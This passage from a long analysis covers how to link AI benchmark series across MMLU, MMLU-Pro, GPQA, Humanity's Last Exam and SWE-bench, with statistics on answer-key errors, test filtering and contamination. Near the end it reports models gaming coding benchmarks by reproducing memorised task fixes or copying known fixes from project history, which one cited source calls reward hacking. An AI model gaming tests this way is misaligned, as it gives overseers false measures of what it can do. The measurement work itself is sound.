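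and the standard error of the slope is 0.08. A slope of 1 means that switching tests changes the level of a series in logits but not its rate of progress. With only nine models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.83 to 1.19, so a moderate difference in slope is still possible.

Each of the strongest models is a poor choice for linking the two tests on its own, although their average is fine. The top three are only 0.4 points apart on MMLU but almost 4 points apart on MMLU-Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best of them on MMLU-Pro and the worst on MMLU. If the maintainer of a series had linked the tests using Claude alone, a later model's score of 70% on MMLU-Pro would convert to 84% on MMLU, compared with 88% using GPT-4 alone. That 4-point difference is larger than all the progress on MMLU between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024.

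This also qualifies the claim in the MMLU-Pro paper that the new test is better at telling strong models apart. With chain of thought, GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo by 2 points on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. In corrected logits the lead is 0.21 and 0.43, so it doubles rather than quadruples. About half of the apparent improvement in percentage points comes from the MMLU curve flattening near its ceiling. MMLU-Pro is still more useful in practice, because a 9-point lead is easier to detect than a 2-point lead.

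### How chain of thought changes the link

Chain of thought helps much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, where many questions only require the model to recall a fact. Compared with answering directly, it raises GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 points on MMLU. The compression of scores near the ceiling can't explain this difference, since the gains in logits are 0.89 and 0.15.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on both benchmarks, with and without chain of thought. The table gives the links calculated from their scores. The last column is for a series that combines direct answers on MMLU with chain of thought on MMLU-Pro.

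| Model | Chain of thought on both | Direct answers on both | Direct on MMLU, chain of thought on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.12 | 1.83 | 1.14 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.94 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.02 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| Average | 0.99 | 1.54 | 1.02 |

The link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is 0.99 logits when both tests use chain of thought and 1.54 when both use direct answers, so the difference in difficulty depends on how the tests are run. A maintainer who estimated the link from direct answers and applied it to chain-of-thought scores would overstate every later model's ability by more than half a logit.

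Mixing prompts can also create a difference in slope that the tests themselves don't have. The mixed column's average of 1.02 is close to the first column's, but its links range from 0.75 for the strongest model to 1.22 for the weakest. On MMLU, chain of thought lowers the scores of the two weakest models by almost 4 points, perhaps because small models make reasoning mistakes on questions they could have answered from memory. Converting GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score with Gemma-7B's mixed link would give 91.4% on MMLU, while GPT-4o's real score with direct answers is 87.2%.

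Meta's data are less sensitive to this. Meta also ran MMLU without chain of thought, and using those scores instead lowers the average link for the same nine models only from 0.83 to 0.78. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unusually low link rises from 0.62 to 0.79, which suggests that the prompt rather than the model's knowledge made it an outlier.

The two sets of chain-of-thought links don't agree very well, though. The average is 0.83 in Meta's data and 0.99 in Wang and colleagues', each with a link error of about 0.04. A gap of 0.16 would be unlikely to arise by chance if both were estimating the same quantity. Part of it comes from how the two groups ran MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o has the same MMLU score in both tables, but its MMLU-Pro score is 74.0% in Meta's and 72.6% in the other, which changes its link from 0.83 to 0.90. The rest probably comes from the choice of models, since Wang and colleagues' five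 include base models not trained as chat assistants. The link error of 0.04 reflects only the scatter within one group's results, so it understates the error in a series that takes its scores from several laboratories.

Such differences in procedure are common. When Wang and colleagues' software can't find an answer in a model's output, it picks an option at random. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different program that searches for several answer formats in a fixed order, and its developers also delete all options marked "N/A". Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a test suite that uses MMLU-Pro to measure general knowledge, runs only a sample of the questions.

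Removing easy questions could also have distorted the link. Wang and colleagues used eight models, including Gemma-7B and a version of Mistral 7B, to choose which questions to discard. These models had answered some of the discarded questions correctly by luck, so the remaining test should be slightly too hard for them in particular, which would make their links too large. But Gemma-7B's link of 1.02 is close to the average in its table, and Mistral 7B's link of 0.75 is below the average in Meta's table, so the effect is probably small.

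### Wrong answers in the key

Some MMLU questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, which lowers the highest attainable score and affects strong models most. A model that scores 60% makes many real mistakes, so a few mislabeled questions make little difference to its score, but they may account for a large share of the errors recorded for a model with a score near the maximum.

Experts reviewing questions for MMLU-Pro found 350 from MMLU that had the wrong answer marked correct, or 2.5% of the original test. They saw only the questions left after the easy ones, which most of eight models answered correctly, were removed. They probably missed few errors as a result, because most of the models would rarely agree on an answer that was marked correct by mistake. The experts also found 385 bad questions, such as ones that needed a missing image, but models can still answer some of these.

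To see how much wrong answers matter, suppose that the highest attainable score on MMLU is 97.5%. The correction for guessing then becomes

p\* = (p − g)/(c − g),

where c is the highest attainable score, 0.975 for MMLU and still 1 for MMLU-Pro. The average link in Meta's data rises from 0.83 to 1.00. This is nearly four times the link error, from faults in one question out of 40.

The link also rises unevenly, from 0.75 to 0.81 for Mistral 7B but from 0.83 to 1.08 for GPT-4o. The slope of the fitted line becomes 1.12, with a standard error of 0.08. This is still compatible with a slope of 1, but the earlier estimate of 1.01 depends on assuming a clean answer key. Errors in the key hide part of the strong models' progress on MMLU. If the slope is above 1 on a clean key, those errors happen to cancel the difference in the uncorrected data.

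Mislabelling should be less of a problem in MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on it and attributed 2% to wrong labels. Since GPT-4o missed 27% of the questions, this implies that mislabelling lowered its score by only about half a percentage point.

Some of these errors don't matter if the goal is only to continue an MMLU series. The link is meant to predict what a model would have scored on the actual MMLU, wrong answers included, so a constant distortion is part of the prediction. The distortion matters more for measuring how fast ability is growing, because the old series then needs the same correction as the new one.

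### Both benchmarks in 2026

MMLU is no longer much use for comparing the best models, but it hasn't disappeared. The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied in 2026 include MMLU and five of its descendants: MMLU-Pro, a corrected version named MMLU-Redux, and three multilingual or Indian-language versions.

MMLU-Pro is still in use, although the Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025. Until then, it gave fairly consistent results for openly downloadable models. Curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to one period of the leaderboard predicted the next period's best MMLU-Pro scores well. The test's developers run a separate leaderboard, and according to AlphaNeural's *MMLU Pro*, a copy of the dataset's description, they added models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude 4.6 series on 11 March 2026.

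MMLU-Pro scores are now close to the ceiling. LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro* page, which collects results for 127 models, ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max first with 89.6%, or 88% after correcting for guessing. GPT-4o's corrected score on MMLU was 85% around the time Hugging Face dropped MMLU for being too easy. By this measure, the best models have less room to improve on MMLU-Pro than they had on MMLU when it was replaced.

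Whether MMLU-Pro counts as saturated depends on the definition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, marks it as saturated. On the index that Akhtar and colleagues use, a test of this size with a top score of 89.6% has high saturation if the top five models are within about 2.5 points of one another. If the index gave all 12,032 questions their full weight, the top five would have to be within about 0.2 points. MMLU-Pro has enough questions to still detect differences of about a point between models tested under the same conditions. Differences in prompts and answer-reading software can easily shift published scores by more than that.

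The link also becomes less reliable as models move beyond the overlap. Qwen3.7 Max's score converts to 96.0% on MMLU with the average link from Meta's data, 96.5% with the link from Wang and colleagues' data, and 94.2% with the link that allows for wrong answers in the key. Near the ceiling, these small differences in percentage points correspond to quite different abilities. Qwen3.7 Max is also about 1.8 logits above the average of the nine models used to estimate the link, so uncertainty in the slope adds an error of about ±0.3 logits. That is several times the link error of 0.04 logits, which applies only to models near the middle of the overlap.

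## From GPQA to Humanity's Last Exam

A link between two tests is most reliable for models that score in the middle of both. Many models have scores on both GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but nearly all are close to the top of GPQA or the bottom of the exam. When the exam came out in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored about 76% on GPQA Diamond and 8% on the exam. By the time models reached 40% on the exam, they scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond.

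### What the two tests contain

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, even with access to web search.

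*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a much broader test than GPQA. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for a $500,000 prize pool by writing questions in more than a hundred subjects. Of the 2,500 questions in the public version, 41% are in mathematics and 27% are in GPQA's three sciences. About 14% include an image. Only 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options each. The rest require a short exact answer, which another model, o3-mini, compares with the answer key.

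A model that improves mainly in mathematics will gain more on Humanity's Last Exam than on GPQA. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA but less than 5% on the exam.

### Keeping the questions that models failed

For GPQA, Rein and colleagues looked for questions that non-experts failed, while for Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues looked for questions that leading models failed. Contributors to the latter had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

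Such a filter lowers the scores of the models used in it by more than the difficulty of the questions would suggest. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 candidate questions, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 40, so its expected score is 50%. If the organisers discard every question that it solves on one attempt, about 50 remain: 10 that it solves half the time and 40 that it never solves. The model solved none of these on the first attempt, but it would solve about 5, or 10%, on a second.

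Later progress then looks faster than it is. Suppose the next model always solves the 20 uncertain questions but otherwise performs the same as the first. It would score 60% on the original 100 questions and 20% on the 50 that remain. In logits, its gain over the first model is 0.4 on the full set and 0.8 on the filtered one, so the filter doubles the apparent progress. A model that is as good as the first but makes different mistakes would also score higher on the filtered set.

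The exam's launch scores fit this account. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options each make up 24% of the exam, so guessing on those alone should earn up to 4.8%, but GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Models that were not used to filter the exam's questions did relatively well. On the questions without images, DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%, a difference within the margin of error, although R1 was 4 points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 13.4%, a lead over o1 that exceeds the margin of error, although it was less than 2 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. Its lead on the exam came largely from physics and from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%. It scored lower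 than o1 in chemistry and the humanities. The filter probably held o1 back, but the exam's emphasis on mathematics also favoured o3-mini.

### Scores with and without tools

Scores on the exam rose quickly after its release. The table separates models that answered unaided from those that could use tools such as web search or code.

| System | Questions | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
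| o1 | All | 8.0 | – |
| o3-mini (high) | Text only | 13.4 | – |
| OpenAI deep research | Early version | – | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All | 21.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | All | 25.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text only | 40.4 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | All | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | All | – | 70.0 |

The scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 come from the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, ran Gemini 3 Pro and other recent models on the text-only questions. A web summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives both figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The highest score in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* in October 2026 is 70.0%, from a table that Moonshot, the developer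 of Kimi, published at the model's launch.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions. This is close to Mythos Preview's score without tools.

Mixing the columns would distort the trend. Tools raise Mythos Preview's score by 8 points, or 0.33 logits, so a series that switched from unaided runs to runs with tools would show a jump of about that size even with the same model. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people also often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part. At launch this made little difference, since o1 scored 8.0% on the full exam and 7.8% on the text-only part.

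The exam also changed early on. When Fortune (2025) reported deep research's score of 26.6% in February, the exam had over 3,000 questions. In April, the organisers cut it to 2,500 by removing errors and questions that were easy to look up (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). To find the questions that were easy to look up, they checked those that a model answered correctly with search but not without it. Scale AI reports that models scored about the same on both versions. This suggests the change mattered little for models without tools, but it could have lowered the scores of systems with search, such as deep research.

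Some of the rise may also come from training for the test. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that developers optimise their models for leaderboards, and compares this to cramming for an exam. The *Nature* paper lists models released after Humanity's Last Exam separately because their developers had access to the questions. The organisers keep a private set of questions so they can check for overfitting by comparing a model's public and private scores.

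### Is the gap between the tests constant?

If the link were constant, the gap in logits would be about the same for weak and strong models. The next table compares five models from the exam's launch with five that Zhai and colleagues ran in early 2026. All the exam scores are for text-only questions, answered without tools. The GPQA Diamond scores come from the models' developers. As with MMLU, the GPQA scores are corrected for guessing before conversion to logits.

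| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Exam (%) | GPQA (corrected logits) | Exam (logits) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 2.3 | −0.94 | −3.75 | 2.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0 | 4.3 | 0.13 | −3.10 | 3.24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 0.49 | −2.38 | 2.87 |
| o1 | 75.7 | 7.8 | 0.74 | −2.47 | 3.21 |
| o3-mini (high) | 77.2 | 13.4 | 0.83 | −1.87 | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4 | 24.9 | 1.18 | −1.10 | 2.29 |
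| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0 | 30.0 | 1.56 | −0.85 | 2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 39.0 | 2.03 | −0.45 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9 | 40.4 | 2.11 | −0.39 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 33.4 | 2.18 | −0.69 | 2.87 |

The average gap falls from 2.96 logits in the first group to 2.51 in the second, a difference of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.15 based on the scatter within each group. The decline continues with Claude Mythos Preview, which has a gap of 2.28. Anthropic reports that it scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, and its score on the full exam is 56.8%.

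The measured gap is not constant, because the average score rises between the two groups by 1.6 logits on GPQA and by 2.0 on the exam. A series that moved from GPQA to the exam with a constant link would show progress speeding up by more than a quarter. Either the exam's filter or faster progress in mathematics would produce this pattern.

The gap falls by 0.45 logits with the correction for guessing and by 0.62 without it. The exam scores have no such correction because some launch scores are below the level expected from guessing.

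Errors in GPQA's answer key could account for much of the decline. If six of the 198 answers were wrong, the highest attainable score would be about 97%, and the recent models would be closer to the ceiling than they appear. Allowing for this reduces the decline to 0.19 logits, not much more than its standard error. The ten models are therefore good evidence against assuming a constant gap between the published scores, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the decline would remain with a perfect answer key.

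### Precision at the ceiling

GPQA Diamond has too few questions to separate high-scoring models reliably. The standard error of a model's score is about 0.15 logits at a score of 60% and 0.36 at 96%. A model at 96% has made eight mistakes, and one fewer would raise its score by 0.14 logits. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 96% runs from about 92% to 98%, which includes the scores of most leading models in 2026.

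The exam is most precise for the strongest models, which GPQA measures poorly because they score near its ceiling. On the exam's 2,158 text-only questions, the standard error is 0.14 logits at GPT-4o's 2.3% but only 0.04 at Gemini 3 Pro's 40.4%. The gap between a model's results on the two tests combines the errors from both. After correction for guessing, the gap's standard error is about 0.27 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 0.20 for o1 and DeepSeek R1. Models like o1 and R1 are the best for estimating a link because they are not too close to GPQA's ceiling and can already solve some of the exam.

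The gaps within each group have a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 logits, about what these sampling errors would produce. A larger set of GPQA questions would therefore improve the link considerably. Longer tests would hardly have helped for MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where sampling error explained little of the scatter.

### Chaining MMLU to GPQA to the exam

A maintainer who wanted one series from 2020 to 2026 could link MMLU to GPQA and then GPQA to the exam. Meta's 2024 table of results, used above to link MMLU and MMLU-Pro, also includes GPQA. Three models in the table are suitable. GPT-4 scored 41.4% on GPQA, GPT-4o 53.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.4%. After the correction for guessing, their links from GPQA to MMLU are 2.69, 2.21 and 1.85 logits. The average is 2.25, with a link error of 0.24.

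Adding the 2.96 logits between GPQA and the exam at launch gives a total of 5.21. That second link has an error of 0.11. If the two errors are independent, they add in quadrature:

√(0.24² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.26.

Each further link would add another squared term. The least precise link dominates the sum, so a better link between GPQA and the exam would hardly help. Even if that link had no error, the total would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24.

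The errors in the two links are not independent if both links use the same scores. Suppose Claude happened to do unusually well on GPQA. This would narrow the gap between its MMLU and GPQA scores, making the first link too small, and widen the gap between its GPQA and exam scores, making the second too large. If the maintainer used the same models and GPQA scores for both links, with equal weights, these errors would cancel completely. The chain would then be the same as a direct link between MMLU and the exam, and adding the errors in quadrature would include GPQA noise that had already cancelled.

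The errors in the two links can also add directly. For example, a new training method might raise scores on each harder test by more than on the one before it, which would make both links too large for the new models. Errors of 0.24 and 0.11 would then total 0.35, instead of the 0.26 expected if they were independent.

For o3-mini, whose exam score is −1.87 logits, this chain predicts about 97% on MMLU, but OpenAI reports 86.9%. In corrected logits, the prediction is too high by about 1.8, nearly seven times the estimated error. The link from GPQA to MMLU causes most of the discrepancy. It averages 2.25 logits for the three models from 2024 but is only 0.72 for o3-mini, which gained far more on GPQA than on MMLU from its training in long reasoning.

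None of those three models had this kind of training, so the maintainer could not have foreseen the problem from the scatter in their links. Maintainers should therefore run a few newer models on the old test whenever a training method changes, even if those models score close to its ceiling.

### Disputed answers in the exam

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a question's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Before the release, the organisers had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and after it they paid people to report errors. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions.

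FutureHouse, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The organisers (Center for AI Safety and colleagues) reply in their *Nature* paper that they reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts examining each question and its author able to respond, and found about 18% disagreement. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one expert disputed. They add that some answers come from contributors' own unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an error, but even the organisers' figure is large for a test on which the best models now score above 55%.

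Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with outside experts and several models. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. One question asked how often a language model should accept words proposed by an identical copy of itself, in a technique for generating text faster. The official answer was less than 100%, because of small numerical differences between computer operations. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, since the question was about the method and not the hardware.

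Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. For five of the seven models in the main table, the gain on the whole test is 26% of the gain on questions with a revised problem or answer. This implies that such questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

| Model | Original (%) | Corrected (%) | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 0.32 |
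| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 0.49 |

The corrected version raises every score by 8 to 12 points. If a maintainer switched to it without rerunning earlier models, the series would show an increase that doesn't reflect progress. The switch would also change the slope, because weaker models gain more. For example, the gap between Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 logits.

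The exam's filter may explain why weaker models gain more from the corrections. If the answer key was wrong on an easy question, models that answered correctly would have been marked wrong, so the filter was likely to let the question through. Once the key was corrected, weaker models could get credit for it. The scores fit this explanation. Grok 4.1 gets 43% of the corrected questions right but only about 24% of the others, while Gemini 3 Pro gets 49% and 48%.

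Another possible explanation is that the corrected key is biased towards answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used frontier models to check answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but does not remove it. The 689 uncertain questions remain unresolved. The 668 accepted questions are safer for a long series, although they leave out subjects whose answers are hard to verify.

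The organisers plan to fix errors and add questions in a separate version, HLE-Rolling. They intend it to replace the original once errors there limit models' scores. That would be late to start testing the same models on both versions.

### Measuring ability from transcripts

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, proposes a way to keep using an old test. Two models may both solve a question, but one may make several mistakes first. The study tests whether such differences in the *transcript*, the full record of a model's work, can predict how well the model will do on harder questions.

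The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They treated a question as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all solved it. The prediction methods used only correct transcripts from these questions, so they could not infer a model's ability from its score. They then measured each model's true ability with item response theory on the remaining, harder questions.

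The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The science questions included GPQA Diamond and some of the questions that Zhai and colleagues had accepted. The most accurate method was *pairwise judging*, in which a language model compares the transcripts of two models. The researchers converted these comparisons into an estimate of ability by using the earlier models, whose abilities they knew.

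| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Saturated scores only (baseline) | 1.37 |
| Text embeddings | 1.01 |
| Rating each transcript separately | 1.01 |
| Simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduces the squared error by a factor of 5.3. Its typical error (the square root of the squared error) is about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous group, and new models are usually better. A baseline that assumed the usual half-year of progress would be a fairer test of what the transcripts add.

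The result is strongest for coding and cybersecurity, the only two areas in which pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline on its own. In science and mathematics, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Hiding the models' reasoning also increased the squared error for science from 0.27 to 0.94. This is a problem for GPQA because many developers don't release their models' full reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models tested.

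The method failed badly on the first wave of reasoning models. For mathematics in early 2025, its squared error was 0.24 for three models without reasoning training and 6.20 for five models with it. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. Removing the reasoning from their transcripts reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar reasoning text was probably only part of the cause.

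Extending a capability series by judging pairs of transcripts could therefore hide a real break. Reasoning models improved sharply at mathematics in early 2025, but a series extended this way would have shown much less of the increase. To catch this, the maintainer would still need to run some of the new models on harder questions.

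## From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key, and these tests can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard programming benchmark, partly because many of its tests were unfair. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken.

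### What the two benchmarks test

The original SWE-bench (2023) consists of problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and programmers later fixed. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The change must pass all the hidden tests, which check whether it solves the problem without breaking anything else.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having developers screen out unclear or unfairly tested problems, which left 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 196 of these take less than 15 minutes to fix and only 45 take more than an hour.

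Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. They published 731, kept 858 private to check for overfitting, and took the other 276 from the private code of startups. The average reference solution changes 107 lines of code, whereas 161 of the Verified tasks need only one or two lines. The makers also added a list of requirements to each task, including names that the tests check for.

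At launch, models that scored over 70% on Verified scored about 23% on Pro, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The size of the drop depends heavily on how the models are run. With a cost limit of $2, GPT-5 scored 25.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%. Without this limit, they scored 41.8% and 42.7% in Deng and colleagues' main results. In logits, the difference is 0.72 for GPT-5 and 1.25 for Sonnet 4, so a link between the two benchmarks based on the capped runs would be wrong by a different amount for each model. Uncapped results also vary. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which allows 250 turns, lists GPT-5 at 36.3%.

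### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

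In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One task was to add support for Python type hints, but its tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

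OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers, and all three could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not spell out, and correctly gave roughly which release had introduced it.

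Other tests are too lenient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because it had found fewer and milder signs of leaked tasks there than in Verified. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

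### The retraction

A day after OpenAI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random Pro tasks. Lenient tests were common, and one task's tests required a wrong answer because they treated "is not one of" as "is one of". A commenter who had audited every task judged 15–24% of them unsolvable.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

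The Machine Herald (2026) reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also found both false passes (8.5%) and false failures (24.0%) in SWE-bench Pro.

Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's audit. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged that a correct solution might fail the tests, and had added the requirements to prevent this. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% without the requirements and the names that the tests use, which shows how much the tests depend on details a programmer could not guess. The July audit suggests that the additions didn't cover all of these details.

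OpenAI also notes that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two scores come from different setups. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's capped runs at medium reasoning effort, while the 25.9% above was at high effort. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own setup, and lists 59.1%, by a different model, as the best score on Scale's standard setup in June. By September the two figures were 89.9% and 61.5%, according to the *SWE-bench Pro* page of Morph, a software vendor. Part of the 57-point rise therefore comes from the change in setup, which is a measurement break within a single benchmark.

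### When the ceiling is below 100%

If no model can pass some of the tasks, the score curve levels off at a ceiling c below 1:

p = c / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the solvable tasks. Solving for ability gives

θ − b = ln(p/(c − p)),

which is the ordinary logit if c = 1.

Suppose a model scores 75% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and a later model scores 60% on the new one. The table shows the link if none, half or all of the tasks that OpenAI judged broken are unsolvable. The calculation uses 82 broken tasks out of 500 for the old test and a broken share of 30% for the new one.

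| Broken tasks that are unsolvable | Old ceiling (%) | New ceiling (%) | Link (logits) | Later model's gain (logits) | Later model's score on old test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 87.1 |
| Half | 91.8 | 85 | 1.61 | 0.99 | 84.8 |
| All | 83.6 | 70 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 81.5 |

If all of these tasks are unsolvable but the maintainer assumes a ceiling of 100%, the link is 0.37 logits too small, because the first model is closer to the old test's ceiling than to the new one's. The later model's converted score is then 87.1%, although the highest possible score is 83.6%, and the maintainer misses almost half of that model's gain in ability. If only the new test had unsolvable tasks, the link would be too large.

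Pro's ceiling is above 70%, even though 30% of its tasks are broken. The model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the agent-assisted count and 482 by the engineers' count, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second. Lenient tests can't explain all of these passes, since they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second.

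A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing the expected name, remembering the fix or looking it up. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on Pro copied the known fix, which models could find online or in the project's stored history. When Jain's team at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, blocked these sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). The ceiling therefore depends on what a model can remember or look up as well as on the tasks. A maintainer who doesn't know the ceiling can at least calculate the link for several possible ceilings and report the range.

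### How contamination biases the link

If a model remembers the fixes for a share m of the tasks and would solve a share q of the rest, its score is

p = m + (1 − m)q.

Suppose the old and new tests are equally hard and a model would solve 60% of the tasks on either without memorized fixes. If it has memorized the fixes for a quarter of the old tasks, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70% on the old test and 60% on the new one. The link between the tests is then 0.44 logits, so the new test wrongly appears harder than the old one.

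An earlier model that scored 60% on the old test before the fixes leaked has the same ability, yet the series shows 10 points of progress. The link then carries this false gain into every later score. For example, a later model's score of 70% on the new test converts to 78% on the old one. If every model in the old series had benefited equally from leaked fixes, the scores would all be too high, but the trend in logits would be roughly right.

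If contamination of the new test begins only after the maintainer has estimated the link, later models seem to improve too quickly. Opus 4.8's score fell by 0.92 logits when Cursor removed access to the fixes, which is more than the later model's measured gain of 0.81 in the first row of the table. Some developers now block this access themselves. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) changed the official setup so that models could not find the fixes in the project history, which makes its scores hard to compare with earlier ones under the same benchmark name.

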